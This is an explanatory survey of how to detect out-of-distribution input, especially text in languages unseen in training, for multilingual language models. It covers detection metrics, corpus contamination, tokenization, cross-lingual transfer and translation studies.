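# Detecting out-of-distribution text in multilingual language models, including unseen languages

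## What counts as an unseen language

A language model is a program that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, characters or single bytes) and uses patterns from its training data to compute how probable each possible next token is. A multilingual model is trained on text in many languages, often a hundred or more of the roughly 7,000 that people speak, but it also accepts text in the others. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means identifying input that is unlike the training data (as opposed to in-distribution input), such as text in one of these other languages.

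Soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, the Juneau Empire, a newspaper in Alaska, asked it for a short story in Tlingit, an Alaska Native language, and it wrote one. X'unei Lance Twitchell, who teaches Alaska Native languages at the University of Alaska Southeast, went through the story with his intermediate Tlingit class. The reporter Clarise Larson quoted him as saying, "It's total nonsense, it's not even close". A reader who didn't know Tlingit could not have told, and machine-written Cree looks just as plausible to readers who don't know Cree. ALTLab's *AI – Artificial Idiocy not Intelligence* (2024), from a language-technology group at the University of Alberta, examines a set of AI-supplied Cree words. The AI had glossed *mîcisow*, "s/he has a meal", as "get", and its example sentences strung real Cree nouns together without Cree grammar.

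The newspaper named the language it wanted, so even a keyword filter could have raised a warning. A filter has no such keyword to find when people simply write in their own language. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) tested a model in a range of African languages and found that it frequently failed or fell back on English in several, including Fon, Tigrinya, Oromo and Bambara. Operators would want to detect these cases before the reply is sent, using only the message and whatever the model computes from it.

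### Scores, thresholds and two error rates

The standard definition of out-of-distribution detection comes from classification. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained on K categories that then receives some inputs belonging to none of them. The model must classify the familiar inputs correctly and assign the rest to an extra category, K + 1. A multilingual language model has no such list of categories, so for languages the task reduces to deciding whether each input could have come from the same source as the training data.

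A detector answers by computing an OOD score, a number that should be higher the less an input looks like the training data, and by flagging every input whose score lies above a threshold. Suppose that a detector has scored ten messages in languages from the training data and twenty in languages outside it:

| OOD score | In-distribution messages | OOD messages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 20 | 2 | 0 |
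| 25 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 | 2 | 0 |
| 40 | 2 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 4 |
| 60 | 1 | 0 |
| 80 | 1 | 0 |
| 90 | 0 | 15 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one. The table's 20 OOD messages and 10 ordinary messages form 200 such pairs. Each of the fifteen OOD messages at 90 scores higher than all ten ordinary messages, which gives 150 pairs. The four at 50 each score higher than eight, which adds 32, and the one at 25 scores higher than four. The total is 186 of 200 pairs, an AUROC of 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

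FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% detection, is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs. Here, a threshold of 45 catches nineteen of the twenty OOD inputs, but it also flags the two ordinary messages that score 60 and 80, so FPR95 is 20% despite the detector's high AUROC.

Both figures treat OOD as the positive class. Some papers treat ordinary messages as the positive class instead, and FPR95 is then the share of OOD messages that get through when the threshold is loose enough to let through 95% of ordinary ones. In the table, the threshold would have to rise above 80, because letting through nine of ten ordinary messages is only 90%. Five of the twenty OOD messages would then get through, so the same scores would give an FPR95 of 25%. AUROC stays the same if the direction of the score is reversed along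 with the class. If only one of them is reversed, an AUROC of 0.93 becomes 0.07.

The direction of an OOD score is easy to get wrong, as a much-cited paper shows. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) counts OOD as the positive class but classifies a text as OOD when its score falls below the threshold. It calls one of its scores perplexity, which ordinarily means the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token and so rises as the model assigns the text lower probability. The printed formula lacks the minus sign and gives the reciprocal. Anyone who copied it and flagged high values as OOD would have built the detector backwards.

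### Three meanings of "unseen"

A language may be called unseen because the training data contain no text in it, because a language identifier (a classifier that names the language of a text) has no label for it, or because the model has no usable competence in it, whatever the training data contained. A language can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. OOD detection is defined relative to the training data, so in that context a language is unseen for a given model if the model's training data contain no text in it, or only stray text.

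A language can have a label in a language identifier but be absent from a model's training data, or be in the training data without having a label. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, work with the Goldfish models, a family of small language models each trained on a single language. Amharic is unseen for the German Goldfish, though any broad identifier has a label for it. Many popular identifiers cover only about 200 languages, as Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) point out in *CommonLID*. An identifier without a label for Ladin, a small Romance language of the Alps, can only give Ladin pages another label or leave them unlabelled. Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, checked web corpora for Lombard, a Romance language of northern Italy and southern Switzerland, and found Ladin, Romansh and Piedmontese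 under the Lombard label. A model trained on such a corpus has seen some Ladin, but a list of the corpus's labels would not show this.

Having text in a language in its training data does not guarantee that a model is competent in that language. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, examined BERT and T5, two older models built for English whose training corpora contained some text in other languages. For some languages outside the Latin script, both models' tokenizers replaced a large share of the input with a placeholder for "unknown", so the models did not receive much of the text that was in the corpus.

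A model is most likely to be competent in a language absent from its training text when it has learned a close relative of that language. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, 2026) gives the example of Mirandese, a small language of Portugal. A model that is strong in Spanish and Portuguese might follow an instruction in Mirandese well enough and still write terrible Mirandese. The paper offers this as an illustration and did not measure it, but it suggests that "usable competence" should be defined for a particular task, because a model may understand a language much better than it writes it.

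The languages an identifier can label don't always match those a model can handle. The African test above used an automatic identifier to check whether each reply was in the language of the prompt, so software could identify Fon and Bambara even though the model could do little with them. Acehnese, a language of Sumatra, is the opposite case. Google's compact identifier CLD3 has no label for it, but GPT-5.4 correctly translated an Acehnese sentence for Mukherjee and colleagues. This is thin evidence of competence, because the sentence had only seven words ("Today is Nin's first day at school") and the instruction around it was in plain Indonesian.

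Asking a model which languages it supports gives unreliable answers. Mukherjee and colleagues asked five leading models of early 2026 to list their supported languages, using twenty English paraphrases of the request. Llama 4 Maverick listed between 1 and 183 languages depending on the wording. GPT-5.4 named 187 languages over the twenty runs but only 28 in every run. The researchers then had each model write a sentence in every language it had listed and checked the results with GlotLID, a language identifier with broad coverage. Counting only the languages GlotLID confirmed, GPT-5.4's figures dropped to 134 and 25. GlotLID's own errors may explain some of that drop, since it returned exactly the right code for only 81.4% of known reference samples. Denials were no more reliable than claims. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "No" when asked whether it could write or speak Acehnese, but in response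 to another prompt it recognised the language and translated the sentence.

### Why absence from the training data is hard to establish

Developers could settle much of this by publishing what they trained on. Few do, and according to Mukherjee and colleagues no major provider publishes even a list of supported languages. Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, is an exception. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes a full-text search index over Apertus's training data, so anyone who knows a few distinctive words of a language can search for them. Searching the data is more reliable than reading how it was assembled. For languages outside a higher-quality subset, the Apertus team took a random third of the documents in FineWeb-2, a web corpus, and a language with only a handful of pages there could have been left out by chance.

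Stray text in other languages also makes it hard to tell whether a language is unseen. In 2022 Blevins and Zettlemoyer examined six corpora that developers had used as English, from the 4.2 GB BookCorpus to the 305 GB C4. They ran a language identifier over every line (for C4, over the first 50 million examples) and counted a line as non-English if the identifier gave another language a confidence above 0.6. They estimated that each corpus held between 300,000 and 406 million non-English tokens, which was under 1% of its text. The shares were larger in corpora from web crawls, including C4, even though C4's makers had used a classifier to filter it for English.

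Because language identifiers make mistakes, the two authors also read 200 of the flagged lines from each corpus. Most were entirely in another language. Others mixed English with another language, paired English with a translation, or were English sentences containing foreign names. The identifier did worst on Stories, a collection of narrative text, where 55 of the 200 lines were plain English, many of them snippets of dialogue, and 22 contained no language.

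Small amounts of stray text in other languages seem to matter for RoBERTa, an English model trained partly on web text. Its ability to predict hidden words in other languages correlated more strongly with the amount of stray text in each language (an absolute rank correlation of about 0.67 to 0.69) than with the language's syntactic similarity to English (about 0.33 to 0.35). The English T5 even beat mBERT, a model built to be multilingual, at tagging parts of speech in German and Portuguese. These correlations don't establish that stray text causes better performance, because languages with more of it also differ from the rest in other ways. Retraining on text verified as English would settle the question. Blevins and Zettlemoyer name this as the obvious follow-up but did not do it.

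The leak persists because of how corpora are filtered. The language filter for FineWeb, a large English web corpus, kept a document if an identifier's confidence in English was at least 0.65, according to *FineWeb2* (2025). About 40% of all documents passed, and the rest became raw material for the multilingual FineWeb2 corpus. An English page that quotes a paragraph of Hawaiian could easily pass this filter, and the Hawaiian would then enter the English corpus. English also leaks into corpora of other languages. *Continual Learning Under Language Shift* (2023) reports that English makes up around 3% of the examples in a Norwegian corpus, 1% in a Danish one and less than 0.5% in an Icelandic one.

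Some corpora are cleaner. Zhou and colleagues audited the Goldfish training sets and found at most 0.1% English in the non-English corpora behind their main results. Each corpus is about 1,000 MB, so at most about 1 MB of it is English, which gives a model trained at that scale little chance to learn English. The same percentage of a commercial model's training data would be far more text.

All these counts come from language identifiers, so they cannot include a language that has no label. An audit of this sort can prove that a corpus contains Danish, but not that it is free of an unlabeled language such as Ladin.

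Even when a corpus labels its texts by language, the labels can be wrong. HPLT, a European project, publishes web text sorted by language and had speakers read samples from its 2025 releases. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) reports that more than 97% of the labels were correct for most of the languages inspected. But only 69% of the "Asturian" texts checked were Asturian, and most of the rest were in Spanish or other minority languages of Spain. In the next release, *HPLT 3.0* (2025), the "Asturian" data still often contained Spanish, and the "Bosnian" data were mostly Serbian.

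Lombard fares worse. In a sample of 100 items from the HPLT 3.0 Lombard corpus, Signoroni and Rychlý judged 12% correct and 87% either in the wrong language or not language at all. Their sample from CulturaX, another web corpus, had no wrong-language items, but 93% of the sample was boilerplate, nearly all of it bot-written Wikipedia stubs about towns and public transport stations. A developer who trained on either corpus could truthfully list Lombard as a training language. The percentages are imprecise because one native speaker judged only 100 items per corpus, but that imprecision is far too small to explain the gap between label and content.

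When people can't inspect a model's training data, they rely on rough priors, such as how much text exists in a language. Joshi and colleagues (2020) sorted languages by available data into six resource classes, from 0 (least) to 5 (most). Class 0 is a poor proxy for "unseen". Mukherjee and colleagues had models write at length in 141 languages. The fourteen class 0 languages were among the hardest, but the share of replies in the requested language still ranged from 0.70 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.89 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Translated test material already existed for those fourteen, unlike for most languages with so little data.

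The other prior is kinship. A language family is a group of languages descended from a common ancestor, and a language isolate, such as Basque, has no demonstrated relative. An unseen language is near if it has a close relative among the training languages and a familiar script, and far if it lacks either. A tokenizer may split words from an unfamiliar language into more tokens. Blevins and Zettlemoyer report that a Basque word takes 1.78 tokens on average in XLM-R, a multilingual model that had Basque in its training data, and 2.59 in RoBERTa, whose vocabulary comes from English text.

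### Changes that resemble a new language

Many inputs differ from the training data without being in a new language. Arora and colleagues proposed the best-known way of sorting such differences in 2021, in work on English classifiers. They divide a text's features into semantic features, which correlate with the label the classifier has to predict, and background features, which are distributed the same way whatever the label. In film reviews, "best" is semantic and "movie" is background. Going from film reviews to book reviews is a background shift. A request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking system is a semantic shift, because the request belongs to a class that was absent from the training data.

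The distinction is useful because it predicts which detectors work. Arora and colleagues compared a classifier's confidence in its own answer with the probability that the language model GPT-2 assigned to the text. With film reviews as the familiar data and Yelp business reviews as the OOD data, GPT-2's probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.987 and the classifier's confidence only 0.575. With five news categories as familiar and 36 others as OOD, the classifier's confidence did better, at 0.789 against 0.602 for GPT-2's probabilities. The pattern held for 13 of their 14 pairs of datasets.

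A change of language does not fit neatly into either background shift or semantic shift. Translating a film review into Basque does not change its label, so the change looks like background shift. But it also replaces the words that carried the sentiment, so the semantic features that the classifier relied on are gone too. In the Yelp result, confidence was a poor detector because the classifier remained accurate on the unfamiliar reviews, scoring 94.4% on them and 93.8% on the familiar ones. A model might likewise handle an instruction in Mirandese competently even though the text is novel. Whether a detector should flag such an input depends on what its owner wants to prevent.

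Some languages are written in more than one script. Serbian uses both Cyrillic and Latin letters, which give a model two nearly disjoint sets of tokens. A model trained on Serbian in only one script may handle the other as badly as a language it was not trained on.

The boundaries between dialects are disputed. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues had volunteers label the language of each line in *CommonLID*, a test set of web text. Annotators gave conflicting labels to 2,137 of the 67,625 lines that more than one of them had seen. Of the 2,043 lines with exactly two labels, 1,218 were labeled as two kinds of Arabic, typically Modern Standard Arabic and either "Arabic" in general or Egyptian Arabic. If speakers cannot agree on which Arabic a line is in, there is no clear answer to whether the training data included that Arabic. The Serbian text in the "Bosnian" corpus poses a milder form of the problem.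 The label is wrong, but Bosnian will hardly be out-of-distribution for a model trained on that text.

Spelling can cause similar problems within one dialect area. Lombard has no agreed written form, and Signoroni and Rychlý list nine competing orthographies. They found the Lombard in FLORES+, a professionally translated benchmark, entirely correct, but even there about 60% of the text follows western conventions and only around 15% eastern ones. A model that learned Lombard from text like this would score a message in Brescian spelling as unusual, even though a list of the model's training languages would include Lombard.

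Some inputs, such as web addresses, rows of numbers, and Cyrillic that a program has decoded as accented Latin letters, contain no language. Language identifiers have no suitable label for these and often assign a language anyway, as they did with some lines from Stories. A score based on a model's own probabilities will not reliably catch them either. Arora and colleagues observed that repetition raises the probability of a text, so a line of one repeated symbol can look ordinary. Such input may well deserve a flag, but it calls for a different response from text in an unseen language, because the sender of a garbled file can fix the problem by sending it again, while someone writing in Ladin has nothing to correct.

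## How models respond to languages missing from their training

*Bal se sorat na ma se nani koyet* means "The dog ate the fish, after he ate" in Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with virtually no web presence, according to *Cartridges* (2025), a paper on handling long documents. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) take the sentence from a linguist's grammar and treat Kalamang as unseen by language models. The sentence is a good example to follow through a model because its unfamiliar words are written in familiar letters.

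### From text to tokens to an answer

Most language models use a subword tokenizer, a program that splits text into strings from a fixed list, ranging from single letters to whole words. Developers build the list by counting which strings occur often in a sample of text. A common English word therefore gets its own token, while the Kalamang word *koyet* will probably break into two or three pieces. The shorter Kalamang words *se*, *na* and *ma* may well stay whole, but only because they are also common words in Spanish, Polish and Italian.

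The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that it learned in training. The vectors for the pieces of *koyet* carry little information because such fragments appear in many unrelated words. The vector for *ma* carries the wrong information because the word means "but" in Italian and "he" or "she" in Kalamang. *Na* also differs, meaning "on" in Polish and "consume" in Kalamang. Later layers adjust each vector based on the surrounding tokens. These adjustments normally resolve ambiguous words, but the model learned how to make them from other languages.

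Text in an unfamiliar script breaks into even smaller pieces. A tokenizer that has no multi-character strings for a script falls back on single characters or, in many recent models, on the bytes that encode each character. In the usual encoding, a plain Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic or Arabic letter two, and a Tamil or Georgian letter three. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Kwiecień (2026), in *Multilingual LLM synthetic data generation study 2.0*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.24 Tamil characters per token, while Qwen3 235B averaged 0.89. At those rates, a Tamil message of 1,000 characters would be about 240 tokens for the first model and 1,120 for the second. Tamil has tens of millions of speakers and plenty of web text, so a high token count can come from the tokenizer's design as well as from a language's absence from the training data. Anyone who uses tokens per character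 as a warning sign has to calibrate it separately for each model.

Some models read single characters or bytes instead of using the list of strings. Such a model receives the Kalamang sentence as 32 familiar bytes, none of which carries a meaning from Polish or Italian. However, the model has to work out words from their spelling, over a much longer sequence. Aycock and colleagues' test of glossing, which means labeling the parts of a word with their meanings or grammatical roles, gives some modest evidence on whether reading bytes helps. ByT5, a byte-level model with further training on about 1,200 glossed Kalamang examples, got 48.6% of whole words right, against 43.7% for the best of several prompts to Gemini 1.5 Flash. The test had only 447 words, so this is a lead of about 22 words. Gemini did better on parts of words, with 46.1% to ByT5's 40.8%.

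In the last step, whatever the tokenizer, the software picks a next token according to the model's probabilities, then repeats the process, even if the input is unfamiliar. A model declines to answer only if its developers have trained it to decline and it detects that the input calls for declining.

In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) tested models on languages that were certain to be unseen. They took ten well-resourced languages, including French, Turkish and Hindi, and swapped the letters by a fixed rule, vowels for vowels and consonants for consonants. The resulting text keeps the original grammar but has words that no model was trained on. The researchers also checked that models could not undo the swap, even with step-by-step instructions. When GPT-5.1 had to translate this text with no other help, it produced unrelated text. Its translations scored under 5 in all ten languages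 on BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of overlap with a reference translation, and even those points came from things like copied names and punctuation. The letter swap is a harsh test because it also removes all loanwords and resemblances to related languages, and most real languages keep some of these.

### What multilingual BERT could and could not carry over

The best early study of real unseen languages is *When Being Unseen from mBERT is just the Beginning* (Muller, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020). They tested mBERT, which was trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, on 15 other languages. The tasks were tagging parts of speech, parsing (linking each word to the word it depends on) and finding names. For each language, they compared mBERT with a much simpler baseline, a recurrent network that reads characters as well as words and has no multilingual training.

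All the systems first learned the task from labelled sentences in the unseen language, usually at least 500. The scores therefore show how well mBERT's earlier training carries over, but not how a model would handle the first message it receives in that language. In a second condition, mBERT also trained on raw text in the language before learning the task.

| Language (script) | Task | mBERT | mBERT with extra raw text | Character-aware baseline |
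|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faroese (Latin) | parsing | 84.0 | 86.4 | 83.1 |
| Swiss German (Latin) | parsing | 41.2 | 69.6 | 32.2 |
| Mingrelian (Georgian) | names | 53.6 | 68.4 | 48.2 |
| Maltese (Latin) | parsing | 74.4 | 82.1 | 79.7 |
| Wolof (Latin) | parsing | 73.3 | 77.9 | 77.0 |
| Uyghur (Arabic) | parsing | 45.5 | 48.9 | 67.9 |
| Sindhi (Arabic) | names | 42.3 | 47.9 | 51.4 |
| Sorani Kurdish (Arabic) | names | 70.4 | 75.6 | 80.5 |

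The researchers called a language easy if mBERT beat the baseline without extra raw text, as it did for Faroese, Swiss German, Mingrelian and Naija (Nigerian Pidgin). Each of these has a close relative among mBERT's training languages that uses the same script, so all four were near unseen languages. For intermediate languages, such as Maltese and Wolof, mBERT needed the extra raw text to beat the baseline. For the hard ones, Uyghur, Sindhi and Sorani Kurdish, it trailed the baseline even with that text. Some cases were borderline, such as Bambara, which counts as intermediate because of its tagging scores even though the baseline did better at parsing.

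mBERT had more trouble with Uyghur than expected, given that it had trained on Turkish and Kazakh, which are also Turkic languages. Turkish is written in Latin letters and Kazakh in Cyrillic, but Uyghur uses a form of the Arabic script. To test whether the script was the cause, Muller and colleagues respelled Uyghur in Latin letters, the way Turkish would spell the same sounds. With extra raw text, the parsing score rose from 48.9 to 66.8, just short of the baseline, and the name-finding score rose from 34.7 to 55.2, slightly above it. Sorani Kurdish, respelled to follow the spelling of its relative Kurmanji, rose from 75.6 to 82.7 and also passed its baseline.

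For mBERT, the number of vocabulary tokens in a script matters less than whether a related language uses that script. Converting Mingrelian from the Georgian script to Latin letters lowered its score from 68.4 to 62.6, even though only about 1% of mBERT's vocabulary is in the Georgian script and more than 77% is in Latin. mBERT was trained on Georgian, a related language. Arabic, Russian and Japanese, all training languages, also got worse in Latin letters.

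The Cyrillic languages fit this account less well. Meadow Mari gained eight points from respelling, while Erzya and Buryat each lost about one point in parsing. The conversion may be part of the reason, since all three were respelled with an off-the-shelf Russian package, with no attempt to match a related language. The paper groups Buryat with the Uralic languages, but it is Mongolic, and mBERT had trained on Mongolian in Cyrillic. Respelling may have made Buryat look less like Mongolian, just as it made Mingrelian look less like its own relative.

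### Naming a language, listing it and using it

mBERT labels text and doesn't hold conversations. For a chat model, the obvious first test is to ask what language a text is in. Chen, Adebara and colleagues (2023), in *Fumbling in Babel*, put that question to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, for 670 languages, 517 of them from a collection of African languages. Without a list of options to choose from, GPT-4 named the right language, or a dialect or alias of it, for 28% of the sentences. On F1, which combines how many of a language's sentences a system finds with how often it is right when it gives that label, GPT-4 scored above 90% for 100 languages and exactly zero for 382.

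A shared script made this task harder, although it had helped mBERT. GPT-4's F1 averaged 18% for the 581 languages written in Latin letters, compared with 99% for the eleven Cyrillic languages. It was 100% for most scripts used by only one language in the test.

GPT-4 mislabelled many African languages written with accent marks, such as Igala and Gokana, as Yoruba. It recognised every English sentence, but it also labelled sentences in Nigerian Pidgin, Somali and Swahili as English. Some of these sentences had English mixed in. GPT-4 seems to have labelled unfamiliar text as the most similar language that was common in its training data, much as a model matches the Kalamang *ma* to the Italian one.

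When the prompt listed the ten or so correct answers for a batch of ten sentences, accuracy rose to 66%. Chen and colleagues suspect that much of the gain came from lucky guesses, so results that depend on a short list of options may overstate how well a chat model identifies languages. On the 517 African languages, AfroLID, a small specialised identifier, was right 93% of the time and GPT-4 8%, though GPT-4 had to answer in three-letter codes in this test, which it handled worse than names.

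Those models date from June 2023. In May 2026 Mukherjee and colleagues published tests of five recent models that covered more than naming. When asked which languages they support, most of the models gave lists that were unstable in different ways. The table shows how many languages each model listed across the twenty paraphrases of the question, and how many of those the identifier confirmed.

| Model | Listed in all 20 runs | Listed in at least one run | Confirmed in all 20 runs | Confirmed in at least one run |
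|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 187 | 25 | 134 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38 | 187 | 33 | 140 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 9 | 18 | 9 | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 183 | 1 | 134 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 7 | 41 | 7 | 35 |

English was the only language that Llama 4 Maverick listed every time. Gemini's lists varied the least and were by far the shortest, but they did not reflect its abilities. When writing long texts in the languages with the least data, Gemini stayed in the requested language more often than the other models. It also correctly identified an Albanian sentence after leaving Albanian off its list.

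The researchers then asked each model whether it could write or speak each of the languages confirmed for it, and separately gave it a sentence in that language to identify. The models generally did better on the first test, so they answered yes for some languages whose text they could not reliably recognise. Some of the paper's examples of contradictory answers should be read with care. In one, GPT-5.4 answers "no" when asked whether it can write or speak "Q34057", then translates a Tagalog sentence. Q34057 is a database code for Tagalog, and "no" is a sensible answer to a question worded that way.

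The largest part of the study tested behaviour in 203 languages. Each model had to write a short story, hold a practice conversation with a language learner, translate to and from English, and write Python code from instructions in the language. The story and translation prompts included an instruction to answer "unable to perform this task" if the model could not do it. The models seldom gave this answer, and in these tasks they typically responded to more than 94% of prompts without refusing, and often to more than 98%. Only the two open models, Llama and Qwen, refused regularly, in the stories and conversations.

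Far fewer of the answers were correct. The usual failure was a reply in the wrong language, a poor translation or code that did not work. GPT-5.4 translated best, with average chrF++ scores of 45.5 into English and 35.4 out of it. chrF++ measures how closely the characters and words of a translation match a reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the coding task, models produced valid Python more often than Python that did what was asked. A model can write valid code without understanding the request, so an operator can infer little about comprehension from a well-formed answer or the absence of a refusal.

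The prompts were machine translations, and their estimated quality was lowest for the languages with the least data, which could have made the models look worse than they are. Mukherjee and colleagues found that among those languages, prompt quality correlated only weakly with success (between 0.03 and 0.34, depending on the task and the measure). Bad prompts therefore add noise but don't explain the whole gap.

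A bigger limitation is that all 203 languages come from the FLORES benchmark, so text exists in all of them and few are likely to be strictly unseen. *True Zero-shot MT* says that most large models have probably been trained on some data in most languages on the web. The older ChatGPT study covered 670 languages, about 470 of them outside FLORES, and the 2026 results don't show whether newer models do any better on those. The letter-swapping experiment suggests that newer models would still answer.

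### A press report of fluency in rare languages

TechRadar's *'A transformative moment'* is much more optimistic, reporting that AI models now perform strongly in obscure languages with minimal training data. Its source is the study by Burkert and colleagues that supplied the Tamil figures above. The researchers work for RWS, which sells translation services and AI training data and announced the findings in a press release, *AI's language gap is closing*, on 13 April 2026.

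The RWS study covers eight models and eight languages, of which only Kinyarwanda, with about 12 million speakers, represents rare languages. For each model, language and task, three professional linguists rated 100 samples without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. In Kinyarwanda, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.56 out of 5, while human writers, who worked under time pressure and without anyone reviewing their drafts, scored 4.50. In the company's previous study, from late 2024, Kinyarwanda scores were so low that RWS advised against using language models for the language at all.

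This is real progress, and the evidence is in one respect better than that of Mukherjee and colleagues, because people who know the language read the output. But it covers only one language, which has a modest presence on the web. Even for that language, Burkert and colleagues recommended only Gemini without reservation. These results are consistent with the wider study, in which some models also did well in some languages with little data. TechRadar's claim is broader than what the RWS study tested, and TechRadar itself cautions that a score of 4.5 does not guarantee real-world fluency.

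RWS also found that GPT-5 fell behind smaller models on several writing tasks where its predecessor, GPT-4o, had been competitive. This finding may matter more to operators, because a list of the languages a model handles well can go out of date when the next release handles some of them better or worse.

### Replies in the wrong language

Replying in the wrong language, which researchers call language confusion, is the failure that software can detect most easily. Mukherjee and colleagues note that GPT-4o scored between 96% and 98% on a language confusion benchmark. They calculate that a service with two billion queries a day would still answer in the wrong language more than 40 million times a day. That figure assumes that the model makes this error as often on everyday messages as on the benchmark's prompts.

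The usual measure is a pass rate. A program splits each reply into lines, identifies the language of each line, and counts the share of replies in which every line is in the right language. A stricter version checks single words. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Easily Confused*, wanted a measure that also registers how the wrong text is distributed. They compute the share p of the reply in each language and then

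H = −Σ (1 − p) log p − Σ p log p,

where the first sum runs over the expected languages and the second over all the others. A reply that is entirely in German, when German is expected, scores 0. With a fifth of the reply in Spanish the score is 0.37 (using natural logarithms), and with four fifths in Spanish it is 1.47. If the whole reply is in Spanish, however, German's share is zero and the first term becomes infinite. A program that sums only over the languages it has detected would return 0, the same as for a perfect reply. Since a complete switch to English is what an operator most needs to catch, the plain pass rate is the safer choice.

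Chen, Li and colleagues applied their measure to eight models from 2023 and 2024 in 14 languages. Confusion was worse when the prompt was in one language and asked for a reply in another. They also report more confusion in languages with non-Latin scripts, but their list of these includes Vietnamese and Indonesian, which both use Latin letters, so script cannot be the whole explanation. Earlier work found that confusion tends to start when the model's next-token probabilities are widely spread. Some of the scores that use a model's own probabilities are based on the same idea.

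All 14 languages have plenty of training data. For an unseen language, the check works only if the language identifier has a label for that language. Even then, it passes any reply that merely looks right, and it would have passed the invented Tlingit story.

### A dictionary or a grammar in the prompt

An operator who knows which language to expect can include reference material for it in the prompt. The standard test of this became Machine Translation from One Book, a benchmark by Garrett Tanzer and colleagues. It asks a model to translate between Kalamang and English using a 500-page grammar, a word list and about 400 sentence pairs. Early results suggested that a model could learn to translate Kalamang from the grammar if the whole book fit in its prompt.

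Aycock and colleagues doubted that the book's grammatical explanations were responsible for the translation results. The original test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and nobody had separated the explanations from the book's translated examples. They separated them and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash on its own. The scores are in chrF++.

| In the prompt | Length in tokens | Kalamang to English | English to Kalamang |
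|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 12.7 | 11.0 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 27.9 | 29.1 |
| Whole grammar | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Only its examples and word pairs | 18,300 | 34.7 | 30.8 |
| Only its explanations | 81,300 | 27.5 | 22.6 |
| Its sentence pairs, the word list and 400 more pairs | 29,400 | 46.6 | 40.7 |

The examples alone did as well as the whole book for translation into English, in under a fifth of the space. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than the examples, but the gap fell to 0.7 when the researchers laid out the example sentences more clearly, with word-by-word glosses. The explanations alone still scored more than twice as high as an empty prompt, probably because they mention many Kalamang words. Across all the prompts, the score rose with the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt. Grammar did help with a task closer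 to its purpose, as Gemini became slightly better at telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones when the researchers added a long list of grammatical features of Kalamang and English to the book's examples.

Later work mostly agrees. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) summarizes the research so far as showing that dictionary entries consistently improve translation, while models make little use of grammatical explanations. A language may not stay unseen, however. The Kalamang grammar is free to download, so newer models may have trained on it. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) avoids this problem by using a grammar of Kanuri, a language of the Lake Chad region. The researchers scanned a 373-page book from 1981 that had never existed in digital form, so the models could not have trained on it, though they may well have trained on some Kanuri.

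*Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that models given a dictionary and a full grammar produce almost usable translations into English from languages such as Chuvash, Dogri and Kalamang, with chrF++ scores between 25 and 55. Bafna and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion with their letter-swapped languages. They gave GPT-5.1 word meanings, three example translations, grammatical details for each word and a summary of the syntax. Another language model then listed the errors in each translation. A single critical error was enough for the worst possible score, and only 11.9% of translations into English and 1% of translations from English avoided that score. The researchers, who speak the underlying languages, also read samples and judged the output unusable in both directions.

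Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. chrF-type scores reward matching strings, and Bafna and colleagues found that a nonsensical word-for-word translation could raise them. Sentence by sentence, these scores correlated only weakly with those of a measure trained to judge meaning. The languages they tested are also harder than Chuvash, which has about a million speakers and a Wikipedia. Their conclusion is probably the better guide for a truly unseen language with no close relative.

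Both studies find that translating out of the unfamiliar language is easier than translating into it. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) attributes this to the model's good command of English, which lets it assemble a sensible English sentence from the meanings of the words. This makes failures harder to detect, because the English will read well even when the meanings are wrong. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) gives examples from models trained on artificial sentences generated for the study from grammar books. One model translated a sentence in Mandan, a Native American language of North Dakota, as a description of an entirely unrelated scene. Another, trained on the Romansh dialect Tuatschin, translated *zarcladur*, the word for June, as "weeder", because the word comes from a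 verb meaning "to weed".

Training can also teach models to make better use of reference material in the prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, prompts with dictionary entries, example sentences and, where available, passages of grammar. They trained one copy to reproduce reference translations and rewarded another according to the chrF scores of its own translations. Both copies were trained on eleven languages and varieties, four of them Romansh, and then tested on translation from English into five unrelated languages: Kalamang, Dinka, Wolof, Guarani and Kachin. The untrained model averaged 18 out of 100, the copy trained on references 9, and the copy trained by reward 27. On the Romansh varieties used in training, the copy trained on references scored higher, with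 60 against 52 for the copy trained by reward.

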